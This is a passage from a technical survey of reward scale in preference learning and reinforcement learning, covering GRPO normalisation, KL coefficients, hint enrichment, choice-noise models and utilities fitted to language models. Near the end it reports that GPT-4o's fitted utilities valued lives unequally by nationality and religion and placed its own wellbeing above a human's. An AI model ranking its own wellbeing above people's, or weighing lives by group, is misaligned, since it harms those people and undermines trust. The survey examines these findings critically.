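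If every type of user answers every pair, a developer can recover the average gap exactly by keeping only the unanimous cases. Suppose five annotators represent the divided population at β = 1. Three favour X by a gap of 1 and two favour Y by a gap of 4. The probability that all five choose X and the probability that all five choose Y are each a product of five choice probabilities. Dividing the first by the second gives exp(1 + 1 + 1 − 4 − 4) = exp(−5). Dividing the exponent by five gives −1, the true average gap.

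The five agree in only 1.9% of cases, so this method discards the other 98%. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any loss of this kind that trains the policy directly and finds the right optimum must discard every case of disagreement. They tested the method by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B on answers from three simulated types, who preferred long, short and medium-length text respectively. The trained policy agreed with the average reward on 71.7% of test pairs, compared with 67.4% for ordinary DPO. Training a separate reward model for each type and averaging them uses all the data but needs more computing and storage.

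Other researchers collect different information. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (2024) shows that, when rewards are linear in known features, one two-way comparison per user is not enough to reveal the mixture of preferences in a population, though richer reports from each user can be. In 2026 Echenique, Fallah and colleagues proved that response times can make the average preference identifiable even from anonymous choices. In their model, people gather noisy evidence until they decide, so quick answers indicate strong preferences. But some people answer quickly out of habit, so comparing two people's speeds again requires an assumption about what they have in common.

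### Stating a scale or doing without one

One response to these results is to keep the strength of preferences and state how to compare it across people. A developer can fit a reward for each annotator or group, choose a normalisation and average the normalised rewards. In the divided population at β = 1, the average favours Y by 1 if choice noise is the unit, but favours X by 0.2 of the range if everyone is given the same range. Because the choice of unit determines which option wins, the description of the method should include it.

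Shirali and colleagues argue that the rule for combining rewards must be a weighted sum. Comparisons don't determine the constant added to each type's reward, and only a weighted sum ranks answers the same way whatever those constants are. Social choice theory gives the same result when only differences in utility are comparable, which rules out maximin and the product of utilities. For fairness, a developer can instead minimise the largest regret of any group, as *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* proposes, but the groups' regrets still need a common unit.

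The other response is to use votes. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers already replace the annotators' split on each pair with the majority's choice before fitting a reward. In the ideal case this gives the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many majority contests they win. Nash learning also works from win rates alone, and it can handle cycles, in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. If each majority is two to one, Nash learning gives each answer a third of the probability.

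Neither rule requires anyone's unit or zero, but choice noise can still affect the result. In the divided population, Nash learning picks Y at β = 1 and X at β = 2, because the pooled win rate crosses 50% between those two values of β. To remove the noise, a developer would have to ask each annotator often enough to learn their favourite. X would then win by 60 to 40, however much the minority stood to lose.

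In practice, Nash learning still needs a KL coefficient, measured in win probability per nat. Halpern and colleagues define the payoff as the probability of winning, and Gölz and colleagues define it as the probability of winning minus the probability of losing. The second payoff changes twice as much for the same change in the probability of winning, so its KL coefficient must be twice as large to give the same policy. Adding exact copies of an answer does not change the total probability that Nash learning gives to it, but adding near-copies can, however similar they are.

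The distortion bounds support Nash learning for a developer with anonymous data, even if the goal is average utility, because no other method has a better worst case. This argument is weaker when each person makes several comparisons. In the example with the 19% minority, such data would show that the same people repeatedly choose A, so a method that used this pattern could identify A as the best answer on average. Gölz and colleagues prove that, even with this extra information, a rule cannot improve on D if it never gives more than an equal share of probability to an answer that loses every majority vote. Nash learning is such a rule, so it would pass over A if A narrowly lost each vote.

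## Training experiments in which the scale changed

Multiplying every reward by ten does not change which policy maximizes expected reward, but it can change the result of a training run. If the objective also contains a term that is not scaled, such as a KL penalty, the optimum of the full objective moves. Even when the optimum stays the same, the algorithm may take larger steps, causing training to overshoot the optimum or become unstable.

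An experimenter can separate these causes by rescaling everything that carries the unit of reward, including κ and any potentials. The optimum then stays the same, so any remaining difference comes from the optimiser. With plain gradient descent, multiplying the objective by ten has the same effect as multiplying the learning rate by ten. Adam, the most common optimiser for neural networks, divides each step by a running average of the gradient's size, so the factor of ten nearly cancels.

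### Two earlier cases

Soft actor-critic, an algorithm for controlling robots, maximises reward plus an entropy bonus. In the original version, Haarnoja and colleagues (2018) fixed the weight of the bonus at 1 and tuned a multiplier on the reward instead. On a simulated four-legged robot, a small multiplier made the policy act almost at random. With a large one, the policy improved quickly at first, then became almost deterministic and stopped exploring. The researchers used a multiplier of 5 for most of their robots and 20 for a humanoid, which is equivalent to leaving the reward unscaled and weighting the entropy at 0.2 or 0.05 per nat. A later version of the algorithm adjusts the weight automatically to reach a target entropy.

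Shortening the time step can make actions harder to rank, even when the designer converts the rewards and the discount factor correctly. Suppose a typical state has a value of 100, and a wrong action reduces the reward by 1 for each second the agent continues it. With steps of one second, the Q-values of the right and wrong actions differ by 1. With steps of a hundredth of a second, they differ by only 0.01, because the agent can correct itself at the next step. A network whose estimates are off by 0.1 can rank the actions with the longer step but not with the shorter one.

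Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019), in *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization*, proved that the Q-values of all actions in a state become equal as the time step shrinks to zero. Their algorithm instead learns the value of each state separately from each action's advantage per second, and adjusts the learning rates to the step length. It kept working at short time steps where standard methods deteriorated. The failure of the standard methods came from the optimiser, since the optimal behaviour was nearly the same at every step length.

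### Oversampling successful answers

Developers often train language models on problems where a program can check the answer, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. A model that rarely succeeds has little to learn from, so many developers add hints to the prompt to get more correct answers, and then train the model as if it had produced those answers without hints. In *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Barke (2026) call this enrichment and show that it changes the scale of the reward.

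The usual training update averages R(x)∇log π(x) over answers x drawn from the policy π. If the answers come from a hinted policy q instead, each answer appears q(x)/π(x) times as often as it would under π, which has the same effect as multiplying its reward by that ratio. In one of Kim and Barke's examples, two correct answers have probabilities of 1% and 4%, and hints change these to 10% and 2%. The success rate rises from 5% to 12%, but the effective reward becomes 10 for the first answer and 0.5 for the second.

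Suppose that enrichment makes every successful answer α times as likely. The expected reward in the objective is then multiplied by α, but the KL penalty is not, and

α · (expected reward) − κ · KL = α · (expected reward − (κ/α) · KL).

The effective KL coefficient is therefore κ/α. Lowering the learning rate cancels the α in front of the bracket but not the one inside it.

Kim and Barke simulated this with values of α from 1/16 to 64, on a task small enough for them to compute the gradients exactly, so sampling noise cannot explain the results. When α was above 1, the intended objective peaked at around step 70 and then fell, while the objective with the weakened penalty kept rising. A developer who measured progress on the hinted samples could see only the rising curve. When α was below 1, training levelled off at a much lower reward because the penalty had become too strong. The runs with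 α above 1 reached a higher reward before the penalty was subtracted, so a developer who doesn't mind a larger KL divergence might prefer them.

Multiplying κ by α would restore the intended balance if α were known and constant, but α usually changes during training. The hinted success rate cannot exceed 100%, so α is at most one divided by the success rate without hints. If a developer adds just enough hints to keep the success rate at 50%, α is 10 when the model solves 5% of the problems without hints and 1 when it solves 50%. The effective coefficient then rises from κ/10 to κ over the run.

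Hints usually favour some successful answers over others, so they change both the scale of the rewards and which answer is best. In a second simulation, the enriched policy oversampled answers with a reward of 0.5, raising their effective reward to 2.15, and undersampled answers with a reward of 1, lowering theirs to 0.46. Kim and Barke gave every update the same length to rule out a difference in step size. Training on the enriched samples settled on the answers worth 0.5, while training on the true gradient eventually found those worth 1.

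Weighting each sample by π(x)/q(x) corrects the bias but adds noise. An answer that the hinted policy rarely gives will be missing from most batches, and when it does appear, its large weight can dominate the update. Kim and Barke developed a less noisy correction and tested it on a 1.7-billion-parameter model with difficult mathematics problems. Without enrichment, training tended to collapse onto the few problems the model could already solve. Enrichment delayed or prevented this even without the correction, so the changed objective can still be more useful than the original.

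### Dividing by the standard deviation

GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a common algorithm for training language models, normalises each answer's reward within a group of answers to the same prompt. The normalised reward, called the advantage, determines how much the algorithm raises or lowers the probability of that answer. Because the normalisation divides by the standard deviation σ of the group's rewards, a KL coefficient of κ is equivalent to κσ on the original reward scale.

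Tang, Kan and colleagues (2025), in *Plan-R1*, prove a limit on σ. If a reward X lies between 0 and 1, then X² is at most X, so the variance is at most μ − μ², where μ is the average reward. This expression is largest at μ = 1/2, where it equals 1/4, so σ is at most 1/2. Dividing by σ therefore at least doubles the advantages relative to the KL penalty. When rewards are either 0 or 1, the factor depends on the success rate:

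| Success rate on the prompt | σ | Advantages multiplied by | Effective coefficient if κ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 2 | 0.05 |
| 10% or 90% | 0.30 | 3.3 | 0.03 |
| 1% or 99% | 0.10 | 10 | 0.01 |

The maximum factor also depends on group size. If a group has at least one success and one failure, the factor can reach 3.0 in a group of 8 and 8.1 in a group of 64. Two developers who use the same κ with different group sizes may therefore apply different penalties.

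Tang and colleagues saw this effect when they trained a model to plan routes for a self-driving car. Their reward is zero at any step where the car collides or leaves the road, and otherwise depends on comfort, speed, progress and distance from danger. Nearly 80% of groups contained no safety violation, so the rewards within them varied only with these four qualities and σ was small. Groups with a violation had a larger σ. Dividing by σ therefore amplified small differences in comfort more than differences between crashing and not crashing.

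The remedy is to subtract the group's average but divide by the same constant, 0.1, in every group. The two methods were compared on a driving benchmark, where higher scores are better.

| Training | Collision avoidance | Speed limit | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of human drivers only | 94.8 | 96.6 | 91.6 |
| Followed by GRPO | 93.9 | 99.7 | 94.1 |
| Followed by GRPO with a constant divisor | 97.3 | 99.5 | 91.9 |

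Tang and colleagues argue that the constant divisor does not affect which policy is optimal. This is true only without a KL penalty, and they used one with κ = 0.1. With a divisor of 0.1, the effective KL coefficient is 0.01 in every group. Under ordinary GRPO, it would be about 0.036 in a dangerous group where a fifth of the rewards are zero and the rest are 0.9, and 0.002 in a safe group with a σ of 0.02. Changing the divisor therefore weakened the penalty in the dangerous groups and strengthened it in some of the safe ones. The better collision score may be partly due to this change in the penalty, as well as to the larger weight on dangerous groups.

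### The objective that normalisation creates

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, work out what GRPO maximises when rewards are 0 or 1. Let p be the policy's success rate on a prompt. Without normalisation, the update follows the gradient of p. In very large groups, normalisation divides that gradient by √(p(1 − p)). The result is the gradient of 2 arcsin √p, so training maximises this function instead of p. Its slope with respect to p, 1/√(p(1 − p)), is 2 when p is one half and grows without limit as p approaches 0 or 1.

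The KL penalty is not divided by anything, so the balance between the reward and the penalty shifts as the policy improves. Suppose κ = 0.5 and the reference policy succeeds on half of its attempts. Without normalisation, the optimal policy succeeds 88% of the time, as in the earlier example with two answers. With normalisation in groups of eight, the reward and the penalty balance at a success rate of 99.5%. With very large groups, they do not balance at any success rate below 100%, because the slope of the arcsine function grows faster than the slope of the penalty near 100%.

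Some programs subtract the KL penalty from each answer's reward before normalising. Yao and colleagues prove that this gives yet another objective, and they report that training collapsed with this placement. For a single prompt and a very large group, the placement helps because σ divides both the reward and the penalty, which returns the optimum to 88%. But in small groups all the answers may fail, and their rewards then differ only by their penalties. Dividing by the standard deviation of those penalties cancels κ, so training pushes the policy back towards the reference policy just as hard when κ is 0.0005 as when it is 0.5.

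Yao and colleagues therefore compute the advantages from the original rewards and add the KL term afterwards. This keeps κ from cancelling, but the effective coefficient still varies with σ.

### Measuring where training ends up

Developers usually cannot compute the optimal policy for a large language model, so they cannot tell whether training has reached it. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* by having a nine-billion-parameter model answer questions with one of four letters. They could then read the probability of each answer directly from the model and compare it with a prediction.

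The four answers had qualities of 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0, and each also earned a bonus for differing from the others in its group. There was no KL penalty. The table gives the probability of the best answer at the point where the expected update is zero.

| Group size | Predicted, without dividing by σ | Predicted, dividing by σ | Trained model, dividing by σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 100% | Not tested |
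| 4 | 87.5% | 68.6% | 69.5% |
| 6 | 81.3% | 81.4% | Not tested |
| 8 | 79.2% | 71.3% | 71.7% |

Dividing by σ moves the end point by as much as 19 percentage points, and the trained models ended within one point of the predictions. The shift arises because σ depends on which answers are in the group, so some combinations of answers count for more than others. It cannot come from an unscaled term, because σ divides both the quality and the bonus. The direction of the bias in more realistic tasks is hard to guess from these results, because the effect nearly vanishes at a group size of six and returns at eight.

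Subtracting the average can also change the objective, but only when an answer affects the rewards of the rest of its group, as it does in this experiment. In a group of two, either both answers earn the bonus for being different or neither does, so subtracting the average removes the bonus. As Gao and colleagues predicted, the model put all its probability on the best answer whether the weight on the bonus was 0, 1 or 5. In groups of four, GRPO without division by σ keeps a third of the bonus's proper weight, and tripling the coefficient restored the intended result.

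### The case for normalising

In *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026) defend dividing by σ as a way to choose the size of each step. An optimiser can safely take larger steps where the objective curves less. They prove that the curvature for a prompt is at most proportional to the variance of its reward. Dividing by σ therefore gives larger steps to prompts with low variance, where the objective curves less.

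The guarantee on training speed is better with normalisation if the standard deviation of the rewards, averaged over prompts and training steps, is below 0.4. When rewards are 0 or 1, this average cannot exceed 0.5, and it is much lower when many prompts are very easy or very hard. The proof assumes that each question has one correct answer and that learning to answer one question does not interfere with learning another. In experiments on mathematics problems, normalisation improved the results of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, mainly in the middle of training, when the reward variance differed most between prompts. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the difference was not statistically significant.

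Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Restoring the Sweet Spot* that, without normalisation, the improvement available on a question is roughly proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the model's probability of answering correctly. Questions that the model answers correctly half the time therefore dominate. With normalisation, the leading term of the improvement is the same for every question the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong. In their tests on an eight-billion-parameter model, GRPO averaged 65.8% with normalisation and 64.6% without. Normalisation raised accuracy by 4 to 6 points in chemistry, biology and tool use, but lowered it by 3 to 5 points in physics and materials science. The biology test had only 50 questions, so these results are weak evidence for either choice.

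Neither argument covers training with a KL penalty. Ge and colleagues leave the penalty out of their analysis, and Liu and colleagues set its coefficient to zero for GRPO. Without a penalty, and with a reward that does not depend on the rest of the group, a policy that succeeds on every prompt is optimal whether or not the developer divides by σ, so the division mostly affects the speed of training. It can still matter if the model cannot do well on every prompt, because it gives extra weight to improvements on prompts with success rates near 0 or 1.

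### When every attempt fails

A low variance may also mean that an agent failed every time. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) trained language models to complete household tasks in the text game ALFWorld, with a reward of 10 for success and 0 for failure. To give the models more to learn from, Wang asked them to predict what they would observe after each action. A program scored each prediction from 0 to 1, and the model received an extra reward of w times the increase in score since the previous step, where w was usually 0.1.

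The increases add up to w times the difference between the last score and the first, because the scores in between cancel, as in potential shaping. The extra reward can therefore change an episode's total by at most 0.1, a hundredth of the reward for success. Yet every ALFWorld run that kept this extra reward and divided by σ collapsed, with the models predicting almost perfectly but completing almost no tasks. Wang compares this to the philosophical puzzle of why an agent that wants to avoid surprises does not stay in a dark room.

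To see the cause, suppose four attempts all fail and their extra rewards total 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 and 0.08. The average is 0.05 and the standard deviation is 0.022, so the advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Making w ten times smaller shrinks the extra rewards and their standard deviation tenfold, so the advantages stay the same. If one of the four attempts had succeeded, the standard deviation would have been about 4.3, and the extra reward would have had almost no effect. Early in training most attempts fail, so groups with no successes are common.

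A learning rule that does not depend on the scale of its input cannot respond smoothly as the input shrinks to zero, a problem it shares with scale-free models of noisy choice. Here the update is the same whether w is 0.1 or 0.01, but changes abruptly when w is exactly 0. Wang tested w at 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. The largest advantages were between 7 and 9 in all three cases, with no trend, and the final success rates were 1%, 0% and 1%. Gradually lowering w during training did not prevent the collapse either.

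Wang's proof that w cancels holds only if the extra reward accounts for most of the variation within the group. The models also received a penalty of 0.1 for invalid actions, so with a small enough w, differences in this penalty would dominate and normalisation would amplify those instead. Programs also add a tiny constant, here one millionth, to σ to avoid dividing by zero, which limits how small a reward normalisation can amplify.

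When Wang subtracted the average but did not divide by σ, the success rate returned to the level of comparable runs without the extra reward. Wang changed nothing else, so this is good evidence that the division caused the collapse. The result also shows how the argument from step sizes can mislead. When all attempts fail, a low variance does show that the objective is locally flat, but normalisation then takes a larger step in a direction unrelated to the task.

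The theorem about potential shaping does not rule this out. It requires a potential that depends only on the state, but the score here depends on the model's own predictions, so the model can change the potential by changing its policy. The theorem also requires the potential to be zero at the end of the episode, and here it is not. A designer could meet both conditions by choosing a proper potential and still have a third problem, because the theorem is about the total reward of a trajectory, while Wang's program normalised the rewards of individual steps, pooling up to 200 steps from the four attempts. The rewards of individual steps can vary a great deal even when they almost cancel in total.

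### Rescaling at the time of use

Normalisation can also help when a developer wants higher rewards without retraining the model. *VGAS* (Kim, 2026) generates DNA and protein sequences with a model that starts from a blank sequence and fills it in step by step. The program works on 20 partial sequences at a time. After each step, it estimates how much each sequence's reward has increased and chooses which ones to copy with probabilities proportional to exp(increase/T), where the selection temperature T has the unit of reward.

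A fixed T is hard to choose because the increases become more alike as the sequences fill up. Kim found that their standard deviation fell by a factor of 4 to 28 during the process, depending on the task. A T that works well at the start therefore makes the choice almost random by the end. Kim's method sets T to a constant times the current standard deviation. Multiplying the reward by any positive number then changes the increases and T by the same factor, so the probabilities stay the same.

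Changing a fixed T is equivalent to rescaling the reward passed to the selection step. On the DNA task, Kim varied the constant over a hundredfold range in both versions of the method. The version that adjusts to the standard deviation reached a higher reward at every value, and its results varied less. At the standard settings, it raised the median predicted DNA activity from 6.84 to 7.33 and the predicted protein stability score from 0.85 to 1.29.

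The method has another constant, which multiplies the gradient of the reward to steer each step. Kim does not normalise this constant, so it still has to change when the unit of reward does. Its values were 11,000 for DNA, 1,000 for proteins and 10 for small molecules, whereas the constant in the selection temperature was 0.5 for all three. The tasks differ in more than their units, but one would expect this pattern if the selection constant were a pure number and the steering constant were not.

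The adjustment also changes the program's objective. With a fixed T, the increases add up to the final reward minus a constant, so selection depends only on the final reward. With a changing T, the increases are divided by different numbers and no longer add up this way. Two sequences with the same final reward can then have different chances of selection, depending on when their rewards rose. The experiments show that the adjustment was worthwhile for these tasks despite this change. The proof of invariance to rescaling holds for any task, except when the standard deviation is so small that a built-in minimum replaces it.

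### Reward variance and the speed of training

The spread of rewards also affects how fast a model learns. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin et al., 2025) proves that training is slow if the reward model gives similar scores to all the answers the policy is likely to produce, even if it ranks every pair of answers correctly. The time needed for a given improvement has a lower bound proportional to one over the cube root of the average reward variance, so a variance a thousand times smaller makes the bound ten times higher. In the paper's experiments, a less accurate reward model with a higher variance could produce a better policy in the same number of steps.

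Variance has the unit of reward squared, so it means little without a common scale. Razin and colleagues assume that rewards lie between −1 and 1. Otherwise, multiplying the rewards by ten would multiply the variance by 100 but speed up plain gradient descent only as much as a higher learning rate would. The problem they describe can occur even on a common scale, because a reward model can use the whole range from −1 to 1 and still give almost the same score to every answer that the policy currently produces.

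A change of scale can affect both how fast a policy trains and which policy it approaches. Comparing two runs after a fixed number of steps, such as 200, therefore doesn't show whether they are approaching the same policy, whether they look alike or different at that point. Tang and colleagues found that their driving model performed about equally well when they varied the constant divisor from 0.0001 to 0.1. That range changes the effective KL coefficient by a factor of a thousand, so it should change the optimal policy considerably, but they fine-tuned for only five epochs at a low learning rate and may never have come close to it. To learn whether a change of scale has moved the optimum, an experimenter must either use a task whose optimum can be calculated, like Gao and colleagues' questions with four possible answers, or keep training until the policy stops changing.

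## Measurements of choice noise and utility in people and language models

Choices depend only on the product of β and the gap in value, so no experiment can measure β until something else fixes the unit of value. Unlike the proofs, experiments can still show that real errors do not follow the assumed pattern and that β differs between tasks when the reward is the same.

### People who pursue an assigned reward

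One way to fix the unit is to tell people what to value. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, call this calibration. They give a person a known reward function, ask for feedback based on it, and find the β that makes this feedback most probable. They then use that β to learn a reward function that the robot does not know.

Seven people took part in the study. Each steered an agent across a 10-by-10 grid of coloured tiles, where every colour was worth a stated number of points, and also judged which of two routes was better. They did each task five times for each of five reward functions. Steering was made hard on purpose by having the agent move six times a second and keep sliding if nobody pressed a key.

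For each reward function, Ghosal and colleagues fitted β to the data from the other four and compared the result with the common default of β = 1. Fitting β improved the rewards learned from steering (p = 0.02) but made no clear difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), which people answered almost perfectly. The gain was clearest when the robot could choose which kind of feedback to request (p = 0.0001). The averages cover 35 trials from only seven people. Ghosal and colleagues do not report each participant's β.

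The default of β = 1 depends on the scale of the reward. Ghosal and colleagues treated the values of the four colours as a vector and scaled it to length 1. If they had used length 10, β = 1 would have described a person ten times as consistent. Using a fitted β with a new reward also assumes that people care equally about all rewards whose vectors have the same length. An experimenter can arrange this for points on a screen, but not for the things people want in ordinary life.

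### What a wrong β does to the learned reward

In Ghosal and colleagues' simulations, overestimating β did much more harm than underestimating it. The simulations represented the reward as a vector of length 1, so the learned reward could not grow or shrink to compensate for a wrong β. Skalse and Abate's proof that a wrong β leaves the ranking of policies intact relies on that rescaling, so the two results do not conflict.

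Suppose a person with β = 1 repeatedly chooses between two options whose rewards differ by 2. They pick the worse option 12% of the time. An algorithm that assumes β = 10 assigns each such mistake a probability of one in 485 million under the true reward function, but one half under a rival reward function that makes the options equal. Each correct choice raises the odds of the true function by a factor of at most 2, so it takes 28 correct choices to offset one mistake. The person makes only about seven correct choices per mistake, so more data increases the probability the algorithm assigns to the rival.

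With β = 1, three correct choices are enough. If we assume β = 0.1 and keep the gap fixed at 2, learning is slow, but the evidence still favours the true function.

Ghosal and colleagues therefore advise guessing a low value for β. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) supports this with 30 simulated runs, in which the algorithm learned best from small numbers of demonstrations when β was set below its true value. A low β makes the algorithm draw weaker conclusions from a few actions. Whether a given β is low depends on the scale of the rewards.

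Fitting β can also partly compensate for errors that are not random. Ghosal and colleagues simulated people who were short-sighted and also overweighted extreme experiences. They measured regret on a scale where 0 is optimal and 1 is as bad as acting at random. This measure passes the invariance check because it is a ratio of differences in return. Regret was 0.37 with the default β, 0.11 with a fitted β, and 0.05 with full knowledge of the biases. Fitting did not help when the simulated people were too optimistic about outcomes. The best-fitting β then varied widely between reward functions, so a value calibrated on one did not carry over to another.

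Ghosal and colleagues' printed formula for demonstrations omits a factor of 1/β. It makes the probability of an action proportional to exp(βQ), but computes the value of a state as the average of Q − log π, where π is the probability of the action taken. Q is in units of reward and log π has no units, so the second term should be (log π)/β. The two versions agree at β = 1, but at β = 0.1 the printed version gives the term a tenth of its proper weight. The error may be only in the write-up, but a program that contained it would no longer treat (10R, β/10) as equivalent to (R, β).

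### Different β for different questions

People pursued the same rewards in both of Ghosal and colleagues' tasks, so the β values can be compared, and β was lower for steering than for comparing routes. Even when β is equal, one kind of feedback can be more informative than the other. In simulations, the robot learned more from comparisons than from demonstrations when β was low, and the reverse was true when β was high. A very noisy demonstrator can take any of many uninformative routes, whereas a well-chosen comparison offers only two options that differ in a useful way.

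*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes a separate β for each comparison, with lower values where a cognitive bias is likely to distort the answer. Because all the comparisons share one reward function, only the overall scale of the β values is a convention.

Known payments can fix the level, as they did for Alice and Bob. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) describes how to estimate each person's β from choices between options with different payments. If someone picks X over Y 73% of the time, but only 50% of the time when Y comes with $2, then X is worth $2 more than Y to them, and β is 0.5 per dollar. This assumes that the value of money adds to the value of the option.

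Without such an anchor, researchers can limit themselves to the ratio of utility to noise scale, which choices do reveal. *Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (2026) estimates both a utility function and a noise scale for a simulated decision-maker, but measures accuracy only on that ratio, so the score stays the same if the unit of both changes.

Graded judgments need a unit as well. When a person can say that one answer is "much better", a developer has to turn those words into a minimum gap. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* points out that the number chosen for this minimum can mean an amount of reward or a multiple of the local noise. Suppose the number is 1, and the reward gap and the noise scale are both 2. The probability that the person reports a gap above the minimum is 62% if the number is an amount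 of reward and 50% if it is a multiple of the noise.

### Near-copies of an option

Researchers can also test the Boltzmann formula without knowing the value scale. Suppose two equally good routes lead to a goal, one to the left of an obstacle and one to the right. The formula gives each a probability of 50%. If someone adds two near-copies of the right route, the formula gives each of the four routes 25%, halving the left route's probability even though nobody's tastes have changed.

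Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, tested this prediction on 80 people recruited online, of whom 77 passed an attention check. In the group that saw one good route on each side, 47.5% chose the left. The formula then implies that exp(β × value) for the left route is 0.475/0.525 = 0.905 times that for the right. This ratio is enough to predict the split with three good routes on the right, without knowing β or the values. The left should get 0.905/(0.905 + 3), or 23%, but 41% of the group that saw this version chose it.

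The misfit would distort a learned reward. In units where β = 1, the first group's choices imply that the left route is worse than a right route by 0.10. A researcher who fitted the formula to the second group alone would conclude that the left route is better by 0.73.

Bobu and colleagues report that the observed share differs significantly from the prediction (p < 0.05), but their test treats the 47.5% as exact, although it comes from only 40 people. Allowing for sampling error in both groups gives a p-value of about 0.07, so the experiment is modest evidence for a flaw that choice theorists had already identified on other grounds.

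Their alternative model, LESS, reduces the weight of a route that has many similar neighbours. It predicted 47.5% for the second group, closer to the observed share. In a further study, 12 people guided a robot arm carrying a mug. One task was to keep the mug away from a laptop. A program cannot list every path the arm might take, so it has to sample some. With one demonstration of the laptop task, LESS gave more consistent conclusions than the Boltzmann model across different samples of 10 to 100 paths. This advantage disappeared with samples of 300 or more. When the researchers pooled all 12 people's demonstrations, the Boltzmann model was more consistent. Nobody knew the true rewards, so the study could not test whether either model's conclusions were accurate.

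LESS also needs a measure of distance between routes. It sums the squared differences in features such as the distance from the laptop and the speed of the arm, then divides by the square of a constant called the bandwidth. Adjusting the bandwidth can compensate for a change of unit that rescales every feature by the same factor, but not for a switch from metres to centimetres in one feature alone, so a programmer has to decide how much of one feature is equivalent to one unit of another.

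### Utilities fitted to language models

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, applied similar methods to 23 language models. They gave each model pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, which ranged from receiving a kayak to a devastating asteroid impact, and asked which implied state of the world it would prefer. The model had to answer "A" or "B". They presented each pair in both orders and usually sampled ten answers to each prompt.

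They then fitted a Thurstonian model, which resembles the Bradley–Terry model but uses normally distributed noise. Each time a question comes up, the utility of outcome x is a new draw from a normal distribution with mean μ(x) and standard deviation σ(x). The model chooses whichever outcome has the higher draw, so

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²)),

where Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given number. If the means are 1 and 0 and both standard deviations are 1, the probability is Φ(0.71), or 76%. If σ(x) rises to 2, it falls to 67%.

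As in the Boltzmann model, choices don't determine the unit or the zero of these utilities, so a convention has to set both. *Moment estimation in paired comparison models with a growing number of subjects* (2025) sets σ to 1. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) does the same when it fits utilities to a language model's choices among 500 concepts, so its unit is the model's choice noise. Mazeika and colleagues let σ vary between outcomes and report utilities from about −3 to 3. That range comes from the fitting convention and doesn't measure how strongly a model prefers anything.

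A language model's choice noise depends partly on its sampling temperature. On a single prompt, halving the temperature doubles the log-odds between "A" and "B", so temperature acts something like 1/β. Mazeika and colleagues report that the fitted mean utilities correlate above 0.99 across temperatures. The relative positions of the outcomes are therefore stable, but the correlation would be just as high if all the utilities had doubled.

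The relative sizes of utility gaps also depend on the assumption of normal noise. Mazeika and colleagues judge their fitted utilities mainly by how often the utilities predict the preferred outcome in pairs left out of the fitting, which tests only their order. Their lottery experiment tests the sizes better. They fitted a utility to each lottery as if it were an ordinary outcome, then compared it with the probability-weighted average utility of the lottery's possible results. The two agreed more closely in larger models, which suggests that the relative sizes of the gaps are not just a product of the assumed noise distribution.

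### Exchange rates between lives

To find exchange rates, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve for each good X,

U(N) = a ln N + b,

where N is the quantity and a and b are constants for that good. They then found quantities of two goods with equal utility. For GPT-4o, released in 2024, about 10 lives in the United States had the same utility as one life in Japan, and about 10 Christian lives had the same utility as one atheist life. GPT-4o's choices also placed its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

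Suppose N American lives have utility 0.5 ln N and N Japanese lives have utility 0.5 ln N + 1.15. The two utilities are equal when there are exp(1.15/0.5), or about 10, times as many American lives as Japanese lives, so the exchange rate is about 10. Replacing every utility u by 2u + 3 changes the slopes from 0.5 to 1 and the gap from 1.15 to 2.3. The exchange rate is still exp(2.3), so it passes the invariance check.

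Adding the same constant to every utility changes the ratios between them. On the original scale, GPT-4o's utility is 2.30 for ten Japanese lives and 1.15 for ten American lives, a ratio of 2. Adding 3 to every utility changes these values to 5.30 and 4.15, and the ratio falls to 1.28. The original ratio therefore doesn't show that GPT-4o values the Japanese lives twice as much.

Even when a rate passes the check, a single figure is exact only if the slopes are the same. Otherwise the rate varies with quantity. If the slope for Japanese lives were 0.6 instead of 0.5, one Japanese life would still equal 10 American lives, but 100 Japanese lives would equal about 2,500, or 25 American lives each.

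Mazeika and colleagues also leave out any good whose curve has a mean squared error above 0.05. That threshold is in units of utility squared, so which goods appear in the results depends on the unit chosen for utility. For example, a curve with an error of 0.02 would pass, but doubling all the utilities would raise its error to 0.08 and exclude it.

The rate comes from prompts about which state of the world the model would prefer, and these prompts do not state that saving one group means letting the other die. Equal utility means that GPT-4o's answers favour neither outcome, which does not establish that GPT-4o would sacrifice ten people to save one if it had to act.

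*UtilityBench* (2026) estimates the cost of a wrong answer to each test question by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to comparisons between questions and exponentiating the fitted values. It explicitly sets the unit by giving the median error a cost of 2, against a benefit of 1 for a correct answer. But the ratios between costs depend on how consistent the judges are. If they rate one error as worse than another 75% of the time, its estimated cost is 3 times as high. More careful judges with the same views, whose log-odds are twice as large, would do so 90% of the time, and the ratio would be 9.

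### Comparing one model with another

Mazeika and colleagues report that larger models have more similar utilities than smaller ones. Several of their measures compare numbers from separate fits, each with its own unit and zero.

| Quantity | Effect of changing one model's scale | What a comparison between models needs |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange rate where two curves are equal | None | Nothing more |
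| Correlation between two models' utilities | None | Nothing more |
| Cosine similarity of two models' utilities | Changes with the zero | A shared rule for the zero |
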